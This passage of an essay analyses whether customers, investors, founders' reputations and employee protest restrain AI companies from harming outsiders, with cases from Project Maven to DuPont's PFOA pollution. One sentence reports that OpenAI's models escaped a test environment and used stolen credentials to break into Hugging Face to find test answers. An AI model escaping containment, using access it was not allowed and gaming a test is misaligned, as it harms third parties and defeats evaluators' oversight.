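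It is less obvious why a European manufacturer would stop buying copper from a company linked to a killing in Peru, since the copper is as good as ever. The buyer may care about the victim, or fear customers who do. Either way, the company loses business because somebody cares about strangers. Restraining an AI developer through reputation therefore still requires concern for strangers, but from the people the developer deals with rather than from the developer itself.

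That can still help, because a customer may act on much less concern than the developer would need. Suppose that switching to a rival chatbot takes a user half an hour. Someone who cares only a little about the victims may think that worthwhile, even if one cancellation makes almost no difference. For a business that has built its software around a model, switching may take months. Large business customers therefore have the most to lose by switching, although they also have the most power over a developer.

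### Which AI harms cost a developer business

The same reasoning predicts which AI scandals will hurt the company responsible:

| Harm | Likely reaction of customers and investors |
|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes or leaks a customer's files | Customers leave because they could be next, and investors expect lower sales |
| A chatbot urges a student to die | Parents cancel or sue, and schools may look for another product |
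| A militia uses a model to black out a distant country | Few leave, unless the press names the model and customers at home object |
| Software replaces large numbers of workers | Sales rise, because the employers are the customers |
| A repressive government uses a model to find dissidents | The government is satisfied, and customers in democracies may object if they find out |

Recruits are most likely to object to the last three, and researchers are scarce enough to choose where they work. Everyone else will often have trouble identifying the company responsible. A reporter can usually find out who owns a mine, but it is harder to establish which model a militia used, and a government can keep a surveillance contract secret. Job losses build up over years and across many companies, so there may never be a single event to report or a single company to blame.

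Users punished an AI company in early 2026. On 28 February, just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own deal. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports figures from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often that day as the day before, and one-star reviews rose almost ninefold. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and another 51% on the 28th, and its in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% and then another 25% on the same days. On 2 March, Claude's US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the interest in Claude to consumers siding with Anthropic.

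OpenAI withstood the protest. ChatGPT's daily American users were only 2% below the previous week's level, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. Its market share later fell, from over half at the start of the year to 46.4% at the end of May, and Pearl (2026) mentions the Pentagon deal when reporting this in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*. But TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* puts Claude at 10.3% of the market in May and Google's Gemini at 27.7%, and points to the advantage Gemini gets from Google's other products. Few people can have moved to Gemini to protest against military AI, since by June the Pentagon was testing Google's models too. According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), ChatGPT reached that number while the public's view of AI was getting worse.

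The users who left weren't acting purely on behalf of outsiders either. One of the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow was mass surveillance of Americans, so an American who deleted ChatGPT could have been protecting themselves. The protest would probably have been smaller if the Pentagon had wanted only to watch people in a distant country.

Counterparties can also punish a company for its restraint. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on its classified systems. Several hundred thousand new subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in around $100 million a year, far less than the billions in sales that Anthropic's executives feared losing.

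Companies' warnings to investors give a broader idea of which harms they expect to pay for. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 harmful AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors before and after each one. The companies had warned of the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack. They had done so in 2% of cases of harm to society, such as damage to the news media, democracy or the distribution of power.

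Two incidents involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, illustrate the difference. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned investors about harms of that type. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the changes. The outlets lost readers and income, but they had little power to take users or income away from Google.

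Filings record what companies and their lawyers expect to matter to investors, which may differ from what eventually costs money. Share prices give similar but less direct evidence. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to test whether investors demand higher returns on shares that are sensitive to news about particular AI risks. They reliably demanded them for only one of four categories. Shen labels it misinformation, but coverage in that category peaked mostly because of news about AI policy, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act. Neither misuse by malicious actors nor socioeconomic harm, which includes job losses, had a reliable effect. The test doesn't measure how investors treat a company after a scandal, but like the pollution studies, it suggests that they pay more attention to what governments may do than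 to who gets hurt.

It is hard to find a frontier developer that lost sales or funding because of a poor public safety rating without a scandal. A poor rating for how reliably an AI agent follows instructions could plausibly have that effect, because buyers suffer when the agent fails to follow them. Most buyers have no such reason to act on a rating of how well a company protects foreigners from its models. If investors cared, they could do more damage than users, because frontier developers need enormous amounts of outside capital.

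### The wish to be remembered well

A founder can want the respect of people who will never be customers. A founder who already has billions of dollars but can't simply buy respect may want it more than money. This motive also applies to catastrophes that would spare the founder, because a blackout or an AI-run police state, unlike extinction, would leave billions of people who might think badly of them.

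Adam Smith thought that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. A founder who wants to deserve praise would hold back even if nobody could trace the harm, and is hard to distinguish from someone who simply cares about the victims. A founder who wants only to receive praise would hold back for fear of getting caught.

People also admire whoever does something first. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, and most people have heard only of Bell. Caution rarely makes anyone famous, because when someone prevents a disaster, there is no event to remember and there are no survivors to thank them.

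A rough calculation shows how a founder's wish to be first competes with their wish to avoid disgrace. Suppose that hurrying raises the founder's chance of being first by 20 percentage points and the chance of a disaster for outsiders by 5 points, and that the public would trace half of such disasters to the founder. Hurrying then adds only 2.5 points to the chance of disgrace. Fear of disgrace alone would hold the founder back only if they minded disgrace more than eight times as much as they wanted to be first. If investigators could always identify the company responsible, minding it just over four times as much would be enough. Good records of who used which model for what would therefore help a founder's concern for reputation protect outsiders.

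It also matters whose esteem the founder wants. Other AI researchers can judge a new model within hours of its release, but may never hear what it did to a village abroad. A founder who cares mainly about their opinion has more reason to impress them than to protect the village. A government that buys the software to repress people may also control the newspapers and schoolbooks, so the victims' account of the founder may not spread far.

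People often condemn harmful work too late to restrain those who do it. Thomas Midgley, who championed leaded petrol and helped to develop the refrigerants that later damaged the ozone layer, received the American Chemical Society's highest award in 1941 and was its president when he died in 1944. His reputation collapsed decades later. Recognition for those who show restraint can take as long. Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in 1944. The colleagues who stayed at Los Alamos became famous the next year, but he waited until 1995 to share the Nobel Peace Prize, which he received mostly for his later campaign against nuclear weapons.

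Paul Berg, who led the biologists' pause of 1974, could do so without giving up scientific fame. His laboratory had already published the first recombinant DNA molecule in 1972, work that won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 1980. Few of the younger biologists who joined the pause had a discovery like that behind them, but their rivals were waiting too. A founder who pauses alone risks letting someone else become known for building the first superintelligence.

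## Employee protest, resignation and bargaining power

A founder who expects no disgrace for harming strangers still needs people to build the next model. Researchers and engineers often learn about a danger before any journalist or regulator does, and some of them care more about it than the founder does. If ignoring them would damage the company, their concern for outsiders can restrain it even when its managers have no such concern.

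### How staff make a company listen

Employees who are harder to replace have more bargaining power. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that the best machine learning researchers are in extremely short supply, and that competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people.

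The decision rule subtracts the cost of losing staff from the private gain, like the cost of breaking a promise. Suppose a repressive government offers a company $200 million for software to monitor dissidents, and 20 researchers say they will resign if the company accepts. If replacing each of them would cost $15 million, accepting would leave the company $100 million worse off, and even managers who care nothing for the dissidents should refuse. The same threat would hardly affect the $10 billion project in the earlier example, because it would lower the concern weight needed to stop the project only from 0.1 to 0.097. Staff should therefore find it easiest to stop contracts that are small compared with the rest of the business.

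Nobody has published a good estimate of what an AI company loses when a leading researcher leaves. The nearest evidence comes from biology. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that when an eminent life scientist died unexpectedly, their collaborators' output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. But Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen later found that scientists who had not worked with the deceased published more in that person's field afterwards. If AI research is similar, a resignation hurts the researcher's own team but does not stop work in the field.

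Most employees are much easier to replace than a star, so they have to act together, and to do that they need to know who agrees with them. Suppose 300 engineers would refuse to work on the surveillance software, but only if at least 100 colleagues refused too, because the company couldn't dismiss that many at once. If each guesses that only 20 others feel the same way, all 300 will do the work. An open letter with 300 names can lead them to refuse by showing them how many colleagues agree, even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the software.

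### Protests on behalf of strangers

The most successful protest of this kind was about a military contract. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon use machine learning to analyse drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. Employees who found out wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 people signed the letter, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published its AI Principles, which included a pledge on weapons that it deleted in 2025.

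The people with most to lose from better drone targeting lived in war zones, so these employees were protesting on behalf of outsiders. Those who resigned gave up well-paid jobs, while those who only signed risked less. Google gave up less than its retreat suggested. The contract was worth about $9 million at first, and although leaked emails showed that managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, even that would have been small compared with the $137 billion Google's parent company took in during 2018. After Google left, the data analysis company Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2024 it won a $480 million US Army contract for a Maven system.

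Google became less tolerant of protest afterwards. In November 2019 it dismissed four employees, some of whom had campaigned against its work for the US border agency. Google said they had broken its data security rules by looking up colleagues' documents and calendars, but the four said Google was punishing them for organising. In April 2024, employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google called the police, dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract.

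The two contracts differed in value, as expected from the arithmetic above, but the protests differed too. A petition is easier to tolerate than a sit-in, and far more people signed the Maven letter than joined the sit-in. Google had also cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, so engineers had less reason to think it couldn't do without them.

Military work became an issue again in February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to keep the limits Anthropic was defending. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI* quotes the letter's explanation of the Pentagon's approach: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

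This is the same problem as that of the 300 engineers, but with companies instead of individuals. If staff at every company would object, and every management knew it, no company could justify signing an agreement by saying that a rival was about to sign one. The letter showed staff at Google and OpenAI that they had allies, but not that their employers would act on it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of that month, and by June the Pentagon was testing Google's models too. The nearly one thousand people who signed the letter were a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and signing it didn't commit them to resign.

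Like the limits it defended, the letter was only partly about outsiders, since the signers included many Americans whom their own government might watch.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

Staff have used their bargaining power most effectively against a board that put a mission above profit. When OpenAI's nonprofit directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

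This threat had three advantages that the petitions about military work lacked: nearly all the staff made it, they had somewhere to go, and OpenAI was worth very little without them. They never had to carry it out. That December, Business Insider reported that few of them had wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. A public letter can hide disagreement because everyone can see who hasn't signed.

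Unlike outsiders, the staff stood to gain from this protest. Investors had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. In their letter, the staff complained that the directors had said letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Directors of a charity with a duty to humanity might reasonably say that, but it would alarm employees because the directors' decisions affected the value of their shares.

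The directors had barely explained their decision, and a later review found that it wasn't about safety, so employees who cared about the mission had little reason to side with them. The letter therefore doesn't prove that the staff preferred money to the mission, but it does show how staff might react if a board stopped a dangerous and valuable model. Anthropic's employees hold stock too, and they can vote on whether the director in one of the Trust's board seats stays.

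### Secrecy and unvested shares

An employee who wants to warn outsiders may not be free to do so. As Saunders described, OpenAI once used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance there, refused to sign in 2024 and expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI abandoned the terms after Vox reported on them that May, and he kept his shares.

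The next month, 13 people published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked them not to punish staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

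The letter listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality and manipulation to human extinction, so it covered both harms to outsiders and a danger the signers shared. OpenAI replied that its staff already had an anonymous hotline. California's frontier AI law has since given some employees part of what the signers asked for, but it doesn't cover most of the catastrophes that would spare developers.

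Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply. Mrinank Sharma's *Why I Left Anthropic* reproduces the letter he sent to colleagues when he resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that the organisation constantly faced pressure to "set aside what matters most". In a footnote, he says he gave more detail in two internal documents, one about strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability, and that he would like to share them but his confidentiality agreements forbid it. Companies need some secrecy, since a description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the public can't tell from Sharma's letter what the pressures were or whether anyone outside the company was in danger.

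Shares can discourage employees from speaking out even without a non-disparagement clause. An employee whose stock vests next year loses it by resigning now, and one who already holds $20 million of stock loses $200,000 if a public warning lowers the share price by 1%. But shares can also make it easier to leave, because someone who has already sold several million dollars' worth can afford to resign on principle.

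Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months at the company and before it had given him that financial cushion. In *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Mills (2026) reports that Coxon's first shares would have vested two months later. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but criticised that company just as publicly. This makes his warning more credible than one from someone whose shares would rise if people believed AI was about to become enormously powerful.

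### Warnings about a danger that staff share

Other warnings from AI company staff have been about a catastrophe that would kill them too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a test. In "Pacing the Frontier", published later that month, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that time, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

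Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that, at an early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. Senior people were more likely to sign, and the signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the letter almost immediately.

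Mowshowitz thinks the letter's mild wording was meant to win more signatures from people who disagree about how large the danger is and when to act. Nate Soares objected that the letter was soft-pedalling. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, they would close it, and they wouldn't begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could help create better commutes. Any letter involves a trade-off between strong demands and more signatures, since a demand that would heavily burden a company will also lose signers. A letter that chief executives are happy to sign puts little pressure on them, though it may put some on governments.

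Several signers cited a danger they shared with everyone else. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies had to coordinate "to survive", and his colleague Micah Carroll feared that "we will all lose together". Under the three conditions for restraint to count as evidence, these explanations are weak evidence of concern for outsiders. The letters described here contain no request for a company to protect the workers its software would replace. Such protection would have meant limiting the sales that pay the salaries of everyone at the company.

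Coxon's resignation six weeks later was also about extinction. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but expected the pressure to make it cut corners later. His post had more than 115 million views within days.

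People leaving AI companies had issued public warnings before, but it was new for colleagues who stayed to agree publicly, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Hubinger gave his estimate of the extinction risk in reply to Coxon's post. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A company can dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled or ill-informed, but it is harder to dismiss the people it pays to study the problem. Anthropic doesn't appear to have punished Hubinger or Marks, which is to its credit, though neither had accused it of something its chief executive denied.

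David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

### What OpenAI's researchers changed

The best evidence that staff have recently changed a frontier developer's policy concerns lobbying. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had planned to give another $25 million to a political group that promotes the AI industry, but Curi reports that he dropped the plan after some researchers openly criticised the group. Employees also told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

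OpenAI denies that its staff were the main reason. A spokesperson told Curi that the company has plenty of internal debate, but that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its positions. Other people close to the companies told her that executives were also adjusting to a political backlash and preferred to shape regulation once some of it looked inevitable. Both explanations are plausible, and employees have an obvious reason to overstate their influence. But a source close to the Trump administration also credited the researchers with influence, complaining that they had "neutered" OpenAI in policy.

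If they did have this effect, it could matter more to outsiders than another withdrawal like Google's from Project Maven, which left Palantir free to take the work. A law that requires every developer in a state to submit to audits also covers the competitors there, so it addresses the replacement argument better than one company's restraint can. Whether the law protects a villager abroad depends on what the auditors have to look for.

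### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Its spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what any of them did.

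The three give their own accounts in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In a post on X quoted by ABC News, he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

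Wang's case is the most specific. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to end the access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information, a technology news site.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI claims to have found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its policies. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the evidence is in confidential files. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a genuine rule about information, as Google did in 2019, and still enforce it more strictly against people whose activities annoy it. The Straits Times notes in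 *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) that all three fired employees had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Many colleagues who kept their jobs had done the same, including some of the 394 OpenAI employees who by then had signed "Pacing the Frontier".

Dismissals can silence people whether or not they were justified. Korbak and colleagues say that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with outside investigators while Korbak dealt with METR. When employees have to guess what the company will punish, their safest course is to tell outsiders nothing, whereas clear rules would let them say anything that isn't prohibited. The three asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise to let auditors work inside the company.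 Clear rules would have little downside for OpenAI, even if it was right to dismiss all three.

### Whether to leave or stay

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, wants safety-minded employees to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that one's own company or country must win the race, since he thinks none of them is ready to safely build the AI they are racing to build. He also quotes an interview in which Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at work, where people focused on making their own part as safe as they could.

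Bengio admits that he did something similar, believing for years what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He doesn't condemn those who stay, and he accepts that they have far more information and resources than anyone outside. He also has a stake in the answer, because his nonprofit, LawZero, needs researchers. LawZero is trying to build AI that is safe by design and has more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments.

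The main objection to his advice is that the people who resign will be the ones most likely to protest. Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality move their children first, and the school loses the people who would have complained loudest. Suppose 200 of an AI company's 1,000 researchers would refuse to work on a surveillance contract. If 100 of those 200 resign over something else, and a tenth of their replacements would refuse, only 110 researchers would refuse the contract when it arrives. People who resign one at a time may also never disrupt the company enough at any moment to change its decision, whereas OpenAI's staff got what they wanted in 2023 by threatening to leave together.

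In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes colleagues who feel caught between these arguments. They worry that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton went to METR. He thinks politicians won't restrain AI companies while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing, and that independent evaluators can make it visible. Moving to an evaluator avoids some of Hirschman's problem, because the objector can keep objecting and the company can't fire him. But METR mostly needs a company's invitation to see inside it, and Korbak says he lost his job over how he talked to METR.

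The answer probably also depends on the employee's job. Coxon trained models, so when he left, Anthropic lost some of its capacity to make them stronger. Sharma had developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and helped put them into use. Many victims of such an attack would be outsiders, and if everyone with his job took Bengio's advice while the rest of the company stayed, the next model might give a militia more help in carrying one out. Bengio could reply that the defences allow the company to release the model in the first place. That reply is convincing if the company would hold the model back without them, but much less so otherwise.

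A resignation helps outsiders most when it reveals something they didn't know or prompts colleagues to act. Hubinger and Marks gave Coxon's warning much of its force by confirming it while they still worked at the company. They would have had less to say about the company's current thinking if they had already left.

### Who applies for the jobs

When conscientious people leave a company, how much it changes depends on who wants to replace them. Frontier developers offer very high pay, and a common worry is that this attracts people who care mainly about money. Experiments that varied what job advertisements offered have found mixed results.

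In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Erika Deserranno studied recruitment for a new job promoting health in Ugandan villages. Some candidates heard a higher estimate of the earnings than others did. The higher estimate attracted more applicants, but people took it as a sign that the job did less for the community, and the most generous were less likely to apply. Generous recruits tended to stay longer and do better work.

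Two other experiments are more encouraging. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi advertised public service jobs in poor parts of Mexico at either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher wage attracted more able applicants who were at least as committed to public service. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues tested advertisements in a recruitment drive for health workers in Zambia. Those that stressed career prospects drew less altruistic applicants on average than those that stressed helping the community. But the most talented applicants drawn by career prospects were just as altruistic, and they got the jobs. In the areas they served, the share of malnourished children fell by 25%.

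These jobs all plainly helped people. The evidence is worse for work that many people think is wrong. *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber, 2020) found that jobs people regard as immoral pay more. In a laboratory labour market, the participants least bothered by acting immorally were the most likely to end up doing such jobs. Employers seem to pay extra because scrupulous people stay away, and the higher pay goes to people with fewer scruples.

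People who expect frontier AI to cure diseases see building it as similar to the post in Zambia, while those who expect it to put millions out of work or strengthen dictators may see it more as immoral work. High pay could therefore attract some altruists and drive away others. None of these experiments tested salaries anywhere near those of AI researchers, and the effect of a raise of 1,250 pesos a month is weak evidence of how people would respond to an offer of $100 million.

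A company can screen for altruism, as Zarkesh says Anthropic does, but it is much less likely to favor applicants who doubt its own project. Suppose two engineers in the earlier example both have a concern weight of 0.4. The one who expects the project to bring other people $60 billion of benefits would want to stop it, while the one who expects $80 billion would carry on. The second engineer is more likely to apply, and to stay after colleagues have resigned. Over time, a frontier developer could fill up with people who care about strangers as much as anyone does and sincerely think the work benefits those strangers.

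## How other industries acted when outsiders bore the harm

Frontier developers are young companies, and most of the harm they might do to outsiders hasn't happened. Older industries have a longer record, and lawsuits have made some of their internal documents public. These documents show fairly clearly what managers knew, what they chose and what the safer choice would have cost.

### DuPont and its neighbours' water

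The chemical company DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's decisions from thousands of documents that came out in court. Shapira and Zingales picked DuPont because it seemed one of the companies least likely to do serious harm. It had a reputation for thinking long term, scored highly on environmental ratings and could easily afford safety equipment.

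In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, reported that the offspring of rats exposed to PFOA had eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had eye and nostril defects too. By 1984 DuPont's scientists also knew that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, killed dogs, didn't break down in nature and built up in human blood. That year the company sent employees to quietly collect tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant, and the samples contained PFOA.

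That May, the heads of DuPont's nine business units met with its chief toxicologist and other scientific and legal staff. They had three options:

1. stop using PFOA;
2. keep using it, but install an incinerator to cut the pollution;
3. keep using it and do nothing about the pollution.

DuPont's executives understood that the company's medical and legal departments wanted to stop using PFOA. But the executives estimated that replacing it would put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk. They chose to keep using it without an incinerator, and the company later more than doubled production.

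The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total at 1984 values. Shapira and Zingales estimate that not having it caused at least $369 million in harm. That figure covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and leaves out all environmental damage.

On these figures, concern for the neighbours could not have justified the medical department's preferred option under the decision rule, because giving up profits worth about $1.1 billion to prevent $369 million of harm would take a concern weight of about 3. But a manager with a concern weight above 18.8/369, or about 0.05, should have paid for the incinerator even if they expected no penalty.

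However, nobody at the meeting had the $369 million figure. The meeting's memo recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". A manager who thought there was only a 10% chance of harm on that scale would have needed a concern weight of about 0.5 to pay for the incinerator. In Chicago Booth's *When It Makes Sense to Pollute*, a DuPont spokesman still says the company acted throughout on a good-faith belief that low exposure was safe. Zingales calls the statement highly misleading, because DuPont had agreed in court to accept the findings of an independent scientific panel, which linked PFOA to the six diseases.

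DuPont's treatment of its own staff makes the good-faith defence harder to accept. After the 3M study, it moved women out of the PFOA unit until it could establish a safe level of exposure. It had set very low exposure limits for employees, and the executives at the 1984 meeting were told that the plant was meeting them. Shapira and Zingales found no discussion in the memo of a safe level for the neighbours.

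DuPont later set a limit of 1 part per billion for the community. When water samples exceeded it, the company raised the limit to 150. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to further study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". They could avoid taking a harm into account by not finding out about it, like the dictators in the laboratory who never clicked the button.

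### Whether the pollution paid

DuPont faced large bills, but most of the money came due two or three decades after the meeting. The right-hand column shows what each payment was worth in 1984, discounted at the 9.8% interest rate of the time.

| Year | Reason for the payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Neighbours' lawsuit over drinking water | $107 million | $15 million |
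| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | about $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | Failure to report risks to the federal regulator | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | 3,500 lawsuits by people who fell ill | $670 million | $31 million |

The total is more than $1.1 billion, or about $100 million in 1984 terms. Skipping the incinerator saved $18.8 million. A manager who cared only about shareholders would therefore skip it if the chance of getting caught seemed lower than about 19%.

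Shapira and Zingales sometimes shorten this to say that a $1 billion sanction in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984. This is true of the actual payments only because about two fifths of the money was due in 2005. A single $1 billion payment in 2017 would have been worth about $46 million in 1984, and polluting would then have been profitable if the chance of getting caught was below about 41%.

They think the perceived chance was well under 19%, because exposing DuPont took several strokes of luck. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took a local farmer's case through a family connection. DuPont's own lawyer had written candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The neighbours' lawyers then spent settlement money on blood tests for tens of thousands of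 people, which gave the scientific panel its evidence.

This argument is weaker than it looks because any particular route to discovery seems unlikely in hindsight, and DuPont might have been found out by another. An amnesty provides better evidence. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency offered one to chemical companies that had failed to report risks, and they sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. A manager in 1984 could therefore reasonably have expected to get away with saying nothing. But no document shows that anyone at DuPont did the calculation, so the figures explain why polluting could have seemed sensible without proving that greed was the motive.

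The people responsible kept their reputations. By the time the press took a serious interest in 2003, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired, and the press didn't connect the other ten with PFOA. Of the executives in the internal documents, Shapira and Zingales found only the chief medical officer in the coverage, and that officer's department had wanted to stop. An obituary of Richard Heckert, chief executive from 1986 to 1989, praised him for ending production of chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer. Chad Holliday, who ran the company for most of the 2000s, wrote a book about sustainable business and later chaired Bank of America and Shell.

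After a 3M employee took concerns about PFOA to the regulator, the company announced that it would stop making the chemical. DuPont then began making its own, but 3M's announcement still helped people living near DuPont's plant. A lawyer for a farmer whose cattle had died learned from it that PFOA existed, and worked out that the chemical had probably killed them.

### The chemical industry's promise after Bhopal

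DuPont is only one company, and its case drew attention because it got caught. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers a much larger sample that wasn't selected for scandal. In December 1984, seven months after DuPont's meeting, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably. In 1989 the main American trade association, to which DuPont belonged, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

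Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, including "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". But the programme set no targets for pollution, and each company assessed its own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, but by 2000 it had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the federal inventory of toxic emissions for 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for a plant of its size and line of business.

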